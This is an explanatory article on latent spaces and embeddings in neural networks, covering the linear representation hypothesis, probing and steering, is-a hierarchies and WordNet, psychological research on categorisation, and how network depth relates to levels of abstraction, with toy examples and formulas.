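# Latent spaces and embeddings as a basis for multi-level abstraction in neural networks

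## Latent spaces, embeddings and how researchers read them

In machine learning, a latent space is the space of internal vectors in which a neural network represents its inputs. An embedding is the vector that represents a particular word, image or other item in that space. Each vector is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that gives the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions. The positions of the embeddings result from training, which adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the training data. Researchers try to work out what these positions mean. They study whether similar items lie close together, whether a property such as gender or tense corresponds to a direction, and whether a general concept such as animal has a position separate from those of specific concepts such as dog.

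### How a network produces its vectors

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. An input therefore has a different embedding at every layer, so researchers have to specify the layer when they describe a word's embedding.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. Every layer then adds two updates to that vector. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state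 at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention update. The state at any depth is thus the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The word "bank" starts from the same vector in every sentence, and the additions are what can separate a river bank from a financial one. Vision transformers do the same with patches of an image in place of tokens.

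After the last layer, a language model has to turn a vector into a choice of next token. For each token y in its vocabulary it holds an unembedding vector γ(y), and it compares this with the final state λ(x), where x is the text so far. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, with the sum written out,

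$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the sum over the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### A small example

In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of four words with two-dimensional unembedding vectors, and the text "The ruler of the kingdom is a" produces the final state (1, 0.5).

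| Word | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 72.9% |
| queen | (3, −1) | 2.5 | 26.8% |
| man | (−3, 1) | −2.5 | 0.2% |
| woman | (−3, −1) | −3.5 | 0.1% |

The score for "king" is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Dot products grow with the length of the vectors, so researchers comparing two words usually divide the dot product by both lengths. The result is the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. All four words have length √10, so the cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for "king" and "queen" and −1 for "king" and "woman".

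Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives (0, 2), and so does subtracting "woman" from "man". The direction of this difference stands for gender in this toy space. All multiples of (0, 2) form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by scaling and adding a chosen set of vectors, so a space of a thousand dimensions also has subspaces of two dimensions, or fifty.

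Principal components describe how a cloud of points spreads. The first is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The four words vary by ±3 on the horizontal axis and by ±1 on the vertical one. The squared deviations add up to 36 and 4, so the first principal component is the horizontal axis, with 90% of the variance. It separates royalty from commoners, and the second component, the vertical axis, separates the genders.

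A language model's predictions do not determine these measurements, which matters for every geometric claim about such models. The softmax uses only dot products between a state and an unembedding vector, never between two words. If we triple the second coordinate of every word and divide the second coordinate of every state by three, all the predictions stay the same. But "king" is now (3, 3) and "queen" (3, −3), their cosine similarity has dropped from 0.8 to 0, and the two axes carry equal variance, so neither principal component explains more than the other. Park and colleagues showed that predictions can be preserved in the same way under any invertible linear transformation of the unembedding vectors, so the training objective does not select an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines angles and lengths. They proposed choosing an inner product that makes concepts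 orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as language and gender. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) partly defends ordinary angles. In its mathematical model of next-token prediction, training by gradient descent tends to place independent concepts almost at right angles, even though the objective does not require it.

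### From distributed representations to word2vec

The idea that a concept can occupy many units of a network at once, as a pattern of activity, goes back to the 1980s. Barez and colleagues trace it to two publications of 1986, in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed such distributed representations and Hinton showed that networks could learn them. An autoencoder makes the notion of a latent space concrete. It is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow layer, so the short vector in the middle has to summarise the input. (Sparse autoencoders, a later variant, rewrite another network's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary.)

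Word vectors became widely popular in 2013, when Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues presented word2vec, a pair of fast training methods, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One method, the continuous bag-of-words model, predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. The other, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts its neighbours. Neither uses a dictionary or any labels. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives "lake" and "river" as an example. Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, similar to the starting and unembedding vectors of a modern language model.

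The best-known result about word vectors slightly predates word2vec. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that "King − Man + Woman" gave a vector very close to "Queen". In the toy space the sum works exactly: (3, 1) − (−3, 1) + (−3, −1) = (3, −1). In real vectors it works approximately. The word2vec test made correct answers easier to get by excluding the three words in the question and choosing, from the rest, the word with the highest cosine similarity to the computed point. On this test, skip-gram with 640-dimensional vectors answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar correctly. Results also depend heavily on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on analogy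 tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its latent space. If so, how far an embedding extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the embedding strengthens the concept in the output.

At the last layer of a language model, part of this follows from the softmax. The odds of "king" against "queen" depend only on the dot product of the state with the difference between their unembedding vectors. In the example, that is (1, 0.5) · (0, 2) = 1, which makes "king" e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "queen". If the difference points the same way for every male and female pair, one direction measures gender for all of them. Experiments must test whether the differences are parallel in real models,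 though Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives them towards being parallel in a simplified version of the training problem.

The hypothesis has a strong form, that networks represent all concepts as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some concepts this way. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data for each claim. They also point out that the mathematical arguments apply to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Nobody has fully explained this difference.

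### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal vectors. They run labelled inputs through the network, record the embedding h at one layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

predicts the label, where g turns the raw result into a prediction. The network itself stays fixed. Accuracy on fresh inputs then measures how easily a linear rule can recover the property from that layer.

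A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its examples, so careful studies fit the probe to randomly reassigned labels for comparison. A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may represent the information in different terms from those the probe tests. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

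Even a high probe score against a good baseline doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the network started with. In a companion experiment, probe accuracy was only 61% for the same kind of network when its word vectors started from random values.

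Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch between decodability and causality in both directions within a single network. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images, which it did without error, and then copied internal vectors from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the same patches changed the answer, even though the probe did poorly on them. A plausible explanation, which Huang and Chang call preliminary, is that the network gathers the count into a separate summary vector, which alone determines the output by the final layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports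 a related problem in a language model. It breaks a probe for true and false statements into smaller components and finds that the components most closely aligned with the probe's direction are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers.

To test whether a network uses the information its embeddings encode, researchers have to intervene. The most common intervention in this literature is steering, which means adding a vector to a network's internal state while it runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers often compute the vector by averaging the embeddings of examples that have some property and subtracting the average for examples that lack it. In the toy model, adding (0, −1) to the state (1, 0.5) swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" and leaves their total unchanged. This is the ideal case, because steering changes one concept without affecting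 the others. In a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it shifted the generated text towards the topic of the bridge.

Steering is less dependable than such demonstrations suggest. Its effect can vary greatly with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). Barez and colleagues also caution that even when steering along one direction makes a model refuse requests, the model may represent refusal in other places and forms as well.

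Both tools start from examples, which don't fully determine a concept's meaning. As Räz (2023) notes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, a unit that responds to pictures of aeroplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. This ambiguity is inherent when one concept includes another. Every picture of a dog is also a picture of a mammal and of an animal, so a probe that separates dogs from cars could have picked up any of the three. The subtraction that isolates gender is also hard to apply to such concepts. Male has female as its counterpart, but "animal" has no natural opposite to subtract, as Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Yet the word "dog", if it is a single token, has just one vector at each layer. This leaves open where in that vector the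 levels of dog, mammal and animal are represented.

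## What a level of abstraction is, and what would show that a network has one

"Animal" is more abstract than "dog" in the sense that it is more general, since it applies to every dog and to many other things. Researchers also use "abstract" for three other properties of a representation, and evidence for those can be mistaken for evidence of generality.

### Four senses of abstraction

Generality orders concepts by kind. A poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, so the three form an is-a hierarchy. Composition orders things by what they consist of. A claw is part of a paw and a paw is part of a dog, so these form a part-whole hierarchy. A representation is invariant if it stays the same when irrelevant details, such as an object's position or size, change. Depth is the number of processing steps from the input.

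A familiar account of image classifiers conflates several senses of "level". Räz describes it as follows: the first layers detect colours and textures, the middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the final layers combine the body parts into animals. In this account, deeper layers represent larger wholes, but not necessarily more general categories. An eye is part of a cat rather than a kind of cat, so a network could fit the account perfectly without having any representation of "mammal".

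Invariance and generality are also different properties. A unit that responds to one particular dog from every angle and in any light is highly invariant but not general, because it picks out a single individual. A unit that responds to all animals in photographs but none in drawings is general but much less invariant. Being deep in the network doesn't guarantee either property. The last layer of a language model has to separate "poodle" from "beagle" when the next word depends on it, and since each layer of a transformer adds to the previous state, details of the input can persist to the last layer. Invariance and generality coincide when a representation ignores exactly the details that distinguish poodles from beagles, because it then stands for something more general than either.

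### Is-a hierarchies as set inclusion

The extension of a concept is the collection of things that fall under it. Writing E for extension, we can define the is-a relation by set inclusion:

$$\text{dog is-a mammal} \iff E(\text{dog}) \subseteq E(\text{mammal})$$

The is-a relation is transitive because it is set inclusion. If all dogs are mammals and all mammals are animals, all dogs are animals. Two different sets cannot each include the other, so a chain of is-a links never loops back to its start. Whatever is true of every mammal is also true of every dog, which database designers call inheritance.

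In a dataset, the examples of one concept can be a subset of another's by accident. If every dog in a collection of photographs stands on grass, the dog pictures are a subset of the grass pictures, and no measurement on that collection can distinguish "grass" from a real parent concept of "dog".

The definition allows a child concept to have more than one parent. People sort the same objects by several criteria, and the resulting sets overlap. A dog, for example, is a canine by ancestry and a domestic animal by way of life. If we draw an arrow from each child to its immediate parents, we therefore get a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops. A tree is the special case in which no concept has more than one parent.

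### WordNet and its limits

Most experiments need a hierarchy to compare the network with, usually WordNet, a database that George Miller's group at Princeton University began in 1985. Its entries are synsets, sets of words that share a meaning, and is-a links connect noun synsets to more general ones. One path upwards from "dog" runs through canine, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal.

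WordNet is close to a tree. In *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, Koeva and Hristov (2023) counted 82,114 noun synsets in version 3.0, of which 1,421 (1.7%) had more than one parent. Nearly all of those had two. Koeva and Hristov want to remove the extra parents because they think only one expresses a true is-a relation, while the others most often express a function or a distinguishing characteristic. Their example is a spoon, which is both cutlery and a container. Having one parent per noun suits their purpose, which is to work out which nouns can go with which verbs. Under the set definition, however, a spoon that belongs to both sets has both parents, whatever the links are called. A network that placed "spoon" under both would be correct, but a scoring method that assumed a tree would count this as an error.

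The number of links between two synsets is a poor measure of how far apart they are in generality. A Shetland pony is about ten links below the top of the hierarchy, mostly because of technical categories such as "odd-toed ungulate", while hierarchies for types of people tend to be only three or four levels deep. Some links are also redundant. Helium has a direct link to "chemical element" as well as one to "noble gas", which is already under "chemical element".

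Early versions of WordNet used the same link for kinds and individuals, so "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman" had the same form. Miller and Hristea corrected this in *WordNet Nouns* (2006) by checking 24,073 candidate synsets by hand and marking 7,671 as instances. They disagreed about some, including the Bible, which one treated as a single book and the other as a class containing the Vulgate and the King James version. They also recalled that WordNet's designers had meant it to describe knowledge of words and had not planned a formal classification of the world. A mismatch between a network and WordNet can therefore result from a problem in WordNet.

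### Hard cases

Set inclusion treats penguins and robins equally as birds, but a distance-based measurement may not. Penguins lack many features that other birds share, so their embedding could lie far from the average bird embedding. A method that assigns each animal to the nearest category average could then misclassify penguins, even if the network answers every question about them correctly. "Birds fly" is a default with exceptions, so not every kind of bird inherits it.

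Set inclusion also requires each thing to be either in a category or outside it. *Natural categories* (1978) reports an experiment in which thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about intermediate cases such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A reference hierarchy can't give a firm right answer for such items.

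The land of Tokyo is a subset of the land of Japan, but the relation is still part-whole, because is-a compares sets of instances and Tokyo is not an instance of Japan. Tokyo therefore doesn't inherit the property of being a country. Its is-a relation is to "city". A model that represents concepts as nested regions could fit Tokyo and Japan as well as it fits dog and mammal, so a good fit would show nesting but not which relation the nesting represents. Part-whole chains are also less reliable than is-a chains. A door has a handle and a house has a door, but it sounds odd to say that the house has a handle.

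Closeness between vectors alone is not evidence of a hierarchy. Training on text can place the vectors for "tennis" and "racket" close together because the words share a topic and appear in the same texts. But a racket is not a kind of tennis or, in the ordinary sense, a part of it, and WordNet classifies the racket as an artifact and the game as an activity.

"Pool" can mean a swimming pool or a billiards game, and the definition applies to each meaning separately. A spoon, by contrast, has one meaning with two parents, because the same object is both cutlery and a container. Experimenters therefore have to identify which meaning of a word is intended before looking up its parent. The word's starting vector cannot distinguish the meanings because it is the same in every context, but its vectors at later layers might.

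### Levels in human categorisation

Decades earlier, psychologists faced the same problem of how to show that a system has a hierarchy when they studied human memory. In 1969 Collins and Quillian proposed that memory is a network of concepts joined by is-a links, with each fact stored once, at the highest level where it applies. "Can sing" is stored with canary, "can fly" with bird and "has skin" with animal. Confirming that a canary has skin then means following two links upwards, which should take longer than confirming that it can sing. Their subjects did respond fastest to "a canary can sing" and slowest to "a canary has skin".

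Later experiments often failed to find this effect of distance, and people's familiarity with particular facts complicated the results. To remove that problem, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, taught people entirely new hierarchies. Response times did not show the distance effect in the first three experiments, which used coloured shapes, artificial bugs and a tree of invented categories. The effect appeared only in the fourth, where subjects memorised pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason along its links, but find it difficult and avoid it when they can. The main alternative explanation is that people compare features, so they can judge that an Airedale is an animal because it moves, breathes and reproduces. A person or a neural network can therefore give hierarchical answers without storing a hierarchy.

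People also favour one level over the others. They normally call the thing they sit on a chair, rather than a desk chair or a piece of furniture. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues named this the basic level in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976). Categories at this level carry the most information, differ most clearly from one another, and have the features that best indicate membership. People can list many features that chairs share but few that all furniture shares, and they can add only a few more for desk chairs. The favoured level depends partly on the person. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, when working in their own field, sorted things into more specific categories as fast as into basic ones and used the specific names as often.

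Within a level, some members are more typical than others. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that an ostrich is. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality in 1975 by family resemblance: typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. Neither typicality nor the basic level follows from set inclusion, so a network could reproduce either without having an is-a hierarchy, or have the hierarchy and show neither. (Direct comparisons between networks and people are a separate body of work.)

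### Testing for an abstract format

Neuroscience offers a more exact test of whether a representation is abstract. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable abstract if a linear decoder (a kind of probe) trained to read it in some conditions also reads it correctly in others. Ordinary probes are tested on new examples from the training conditions, whereas this test uses conditions left out of training entirely.

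Two invented arrangements of four concepts show why this matters. In the first, dog is at (1, 1), salmon at (1, −1), car at (−1, 1) and boat at (−1, −1). A decoder trained to separate dog from car relies on the first coordinate, which also separates salmon from boat. In the second, each concept has its own dimension, with dog at (1, 0, 0, 0), salmon at (0, 1, 0, 0), car at (0, 0, 1, 0) and boat at (0, 0, 0, 1). A decoder trained on all four can still separate animals from vehicles, using the weights (1, 1, −1, −1). But a decoder trained only on dog and car learns the weights (1, 0, −1, 0), which give salmon and boat the same score of zero. Both arrangements contain the information needed to tell animals from vehicles, but a rule learned from one animal and one vehicle carries over to the others only in the first.

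Bernardi and colleagues checked their method on a small network that received handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and had to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4.

1. Treat each digit as a condition and record the network's internal vectors for many images of it.
2. Divide the eight digits into two groups of four, here even and odd. There are 35 possible divisions, and most have no obvious meaning.
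3. Train a linear decoder on three digits from each group, for example 2, 4 and 6 against 1, 3 and 5.
4. Measure its accuracy on the digits left out, 8 and 7.
5. Repeat this for all 16 choices of left-out pair and average the results.
6. Compare the average with the averages from artificial data in which the eight clouds of points sit at random locations.

An ordinary decoder read all 35 divisions from the second hidden layer with an average accuracy of 0.96, but only parity and size passed the cross-condition test. Since the network was trained on exactly those two divisions, the experiment mainly shows that the test finds structure where we would expect it and rejects divisions that are merely decodable.

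The same gap appeared in the brains of two monkeys that learned a task with two unmarked contexts, which determined the right response to each of four images. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on conditions left out of its training. A format that generalizes across conditions can develop with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes cells whose preferences for context were unrelated across two sets of stimuli early in learning and positively correlated by the end.

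Abstraction in this sense is closest to invariance. Parity and size are independent properties of a digit, and neither is a subcategory of the other. Dog and animal are not independent, because every dog is an animal, so researchers cannot test all four combinations of the two. They can instead train a decoder to distinguish dogs and salmon from cars and boats, then test whether it distinguishes penguins from hammers. Success would show that the network represents something common to animals, but not that "mammal" lies between dog and animal. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, the left-out conditions are new only to the decoder. Their monkeys had already encountered all of them many times, and a language model's training text likewise includes penguins.

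### Five standards of evidence

Decodable levels are the weakest evidence for a hierarchy. To meet this standard, separate probes should recover dog, mammal and animal from the same vectors, using examples that distinguish the levels. Cats, for instance, separate dog from mammal, and trout separate mammal from animal. Passing this test can mean little, since the digit network would have passed it for 35 different divisions.

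A stronger claim is that the levels are arranged as expected from the hierarchy. To test it, researchers have to state the expected arrangement before they measure. They might predict that dog lies closer to cat than to trout, and closer to trout than to hammer. Their prediction must also distinguish parent from child, because distance is symmetric and the is-a relation is not. All dogs are mammals, but most mammals are not dogs.

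The arrangement should then stand out from shuffled controls, which the researcher creates by reassigning the words or labels at random and repeating the whole measurement many times. These controls are necessary because some methods find structure in any data. Standard hierarchical clustering, for example, returns a tree even for random points. In a space of a thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so nearly right angles are expected by chance and give little support to a theory that predicts them. One measure Bernardi and colleagues use pairs up conditions from two groups, takes the difference vector for each pair, and calculates how parallel these vectors are. Keeping the highest score from all 24 possible pairings inflates the result even for random data, so they put shuffled data through the same procedure 1,000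 times.

The choice of shuffle determines what the comparison can rule out. If the shuffle replaces a group of birds with "cactus", "sonata" and "Tuesday", the real group will score higher simply because birds resemble one another. A stricter control keeps groups of similar words intact and reassigns only their parents, for instance by placing the birds under "vehicle". Bernardi and colleagues used two controls for a similar reason. One scrambles the condition labels separately for each neuron, which destroys nearly all structure. The other moves the conditions to random positions but preserves the overall spread of their centres and much of the shape of the noise around them.

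None of this shows that the network uses the arrangement. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, performance on the cross-condition test for context fell by between 0.07 and 0.11. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, but with much larger uncertainty, and the change was not significant. This suggests that the format matters for behaviour, but the evidence is correlational, and the contrast between the two measures is weaker than the difference in significance implies. In an artificial network, researchers can intervene directly. If a model uses a parent concept, adding the direction for "animal" should make animal words in general more likely, and replacing "dog" with "cat" should leave conclusions that depend only on "mammal" unchanged. Murphy and colleagues' example of an invented dog breed, the muffelet, suggests a further test. A person told that a muffelet is a dog can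 infer that it has four legs and probably barks. If a model makes the same inference, removing its representation of "dog" should disrupt that inference.

The most demanding standard is coherence over more than two levels. A network can pass one test relating dog to mammal and another relating mammal to animal while using different representations of "mammal", one that contrasts it with dogs and one that contrasts it with fish. In a coherent hierarchy, the same representation serves as the parent in one pair and the child in the other, and the relation between dog and animal follows from the two links. Where a concept has several parents, as dog does, this has to hold along every path. Some designers of sparse autoencoders have made such conditions formal requirements. People do not always meet this standard. Someone may agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that chairs are furniture,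 but still deny that a car seat is furniture.

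## Network depth and levels of abstraction

The oldest explanation of how a network could hold several levels of abstraction is that each layer builds more abstract concepts from those of the layer before. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) still describes image networks this way and compares them to the primate visual cortex, where early areas encode orientation and fine detail and later areas encode objects. There is good evidence for such a progression, but most of it concerns composition and invariance, so it is only weak evidence about whether a network represents "animal" and "dog" in different layers.

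### Edges, parts and objects

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus gave the classic illustration of abstraction increasing with depth in 2014. They traced the strongest responses of individual units in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, back to the pixels that caused them. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, units in the third to textures, and units in the fourth to patterns such as dog faces and birds' legs. In the fifth layer, some units responded to whole objects in varying poses. *HD-CNN* (2014) applies this finding in a classifier whose branches for broad and narrow categories share their early layers, because both kinds of category depend on corners and edges.

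In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined the weights between units in neural networks and called the connected groups circuits. One unit in the image network InceptionV1 detected whole cars by combining window detectors in the upper part of its field of view with wheel detectors in the lower part. In another circuit, separate units detected dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and a later unit responded to both, which made it invariant to direction. A later unit could in principle represent "mammal" in a similar way, by responding to both dog and cat detectors.

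These studies relied on people inspecting selected units. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis automated the search in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* and measured how concepts in one layer affect those in later ones. Their method works on one class of image at a time, such as tow trucks.

1. Run the images through the network and, at each chosen layer, divide them into regions with similar internal vectors.
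2. Cluster the regions from all the images. The centre of each cluster is a concept at that layer.
3. For an earlier concept q, find the direction that separates its regions from random images in the earlier layer.
4. For each region x belonging to a later concept r, calculate whether a small step in the direction of q in the earlier layer would bring the later layer's vector closer to the centre of r.

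The strength of the connection is the fraction of regions for which it would:

$$e_{q \to r} = \frac{\left|\{x \in M_r : S_{q,r}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|M_r|}$$

Here $M_r$ is the set of regions belonging to r, and $S_{q,r}(x)$ is positive when the step brings the vector closer. The measure does not account for the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every region would score 1.

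In the image network VGG16, concepts for wheels and for asphalt in layer 8 contributed to a concept for wheels on a road in layer 9. To check that such concepts matter to the network, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one at each of four layers, for 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. In three networks of different designs, the number of concepts per class peaked roughly 30–40% of the way through the network, at about 20, and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. Connections between concepts appeared to strengthen with depth when the analysis covered four layers, but when it covered all layers, the average strength in VGG16 fell towards the end.

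The connectome is the strongest evidence that image networks assemble parts into wholes across layers. It can't show where general categories lie, because a graph built only from pictures of jays can't reveal a concept that jays share with other animals. In one example, the network GoogLeNet had a finer category near its output. The last layer analysed for the class "jay" had one concept for blue jays and another for other jays.

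### Early, middle and late layers of language models

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examined the layers of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. From earlier to later layers, probes recovered the traditional steps of language processing in roughly the traditional order: parts of speech, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. This order was an average over many sentences. In individual cases, the model revised an early decision using information from later layers, and information about meaning was spread over many more layers than information about grammar. The order also describes processing steps, which need not be levels of abstraction. Knowing whom "she" refers to may take more computation than knowing that "she" is a pronoun, but neither fact is a more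 general version of the other.

Later work on larger models replaced the pipeline with a rougher division into three stages. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The early layers contained features tied to the words and language of the prompt. In the middle layers, the same features for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages, and the late layers contained features that promoted the answer in the right language. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language, so it was using the shared features. Feature sharing across languages was greatest in the middle layers, and was greater than in a smaller model.

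The features shared across languages are good evidence of invariance. But "small" and "petit" are equally general, so a feature that responds to both is no closer to a parent concept than either word is. Abstraction in the sense of invariance also rises and then falls with depth, because a language model has to output a particular word in a particular language. The view that the deepest layers are the most abstract therefore fits language models poorly.

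Few studies have looked at is-a relations layer by layer. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes on pairs of words from WordNet to tell whether the second word was more general than the first, more specific, a synonym, an antonym or unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes recognised pairs such as "dog, animal" with an average accuracy of 66% across the 32 layers and 75% at the best layer. For pairs such as "dog, beagle", accuracy averaged 80% and reached 84% at the best layer. The best layer varied between models and relations, with wide margins of error, and they concluded that there are no distinct relation layers.

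They also place most of the signal in the middle of the network, but their summary measure gives this weak support. It averages the layer numbers, weighted by the accuracy at each layer:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} a_\ell}$$

If accuracy $a_\ell$ were the same at every layer, the result would be exactly the midpoint. A value near the middle is therefore consistent with both uniform accuracy and a peak in the middle layers. The probes also detect a relation between two words, which a model could represent at any layer without representing "animal" and "dog" at different depths.

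### The Random Hierarchy Model

Depth may produce levels of abstraction because the data already have levels. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, tested this explanation on artificial data whose structure they controlled completely. Their Random Hierarchy Model uses rules to replace an example's class label with a string of s high-level features, then each of these with s features of the next level down. After L rounds of replacement, the example consists of $d = s^L$ low-level features. The network receives only this final string and the label.

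Every feature has m alternative expansions, which the researchers draw at random when they set up the task. Each example uses a random choice among them. No two features share an expansion, so the string always determines the label. In an invented illustration with s = 2 and m = 2, "bird" might expand to (head, wing) or (head, tail), and "head" to (beak, eye) or (crest, eye). Cagnetta and colleagues would call (beak, eye) and (crest, eye) synonyms because both stand for the same feature one level up.

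The efficient way to solve the task is to recognise the synonyms, replace each group of s features with the single feature it stands for, and repeat until only the label remains. Every round shortens the string by a factor of s, and a deep network can carry out one round per layer. With $n_c$ classes, there are $n_c m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ possible examples. Two-layer networks learned the task only when they had seen a substantial fraction of them. Networks with more layers than the task has levels needed only about

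$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

examples. The table applies these formulas to a task with s = 2 and with eight classes, eight expansions per feature and eight symbols at each level.

| Levels (L) | Input length (d) | Examples a deep network needs | All possible examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The formula for $P^*$ follows from counting how many training examples of each class have a given group of low-level features at a given position. Synonymous groups have the same class frequencies, while other groups usually have different ones. With $v$ symbols at each level, these differences have a relative size of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$. The sampling noise in a training set of $P$ examples is about $(P/n_c mv)^{-1/2}$, which falls below the differences once $P$ exceeds $n_c m^L$. A learner can then identify the lowest-level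 synonyms without knowing anything about the levels in between. Depth helps only if the labels carry detectable information about the low-level features. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between these features and the labels, deep networks stayed close to random guessing even after training on over 90% of all examples.

To see whether networks really work this way, the researchers swapped groups of features for their synonyms and measured how much each layer's vector changed:

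$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y)\rVert^2\rangle}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the vector at layer k for example x, $P_l$ swaps the synonyms at level l, and the denominator is the average squared distance between two examples x and y. A value near 0 means the swap barely changes the vector. In trained convolutional networks, swaps at level l stopped affecting the vectors from layer l + 1 onwards, so each successive layer discarded another level of detail.

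Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks from a number of examples that grows roughly as $m^L$. They train the network one layer at a time and build the branching factor $s$ into its design. The other half of the claim, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, remains a conjecture supported by experiments.

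Evidence that real images have this structure is less direct. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 expansions per feature. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but the wide range makes it a loose check.

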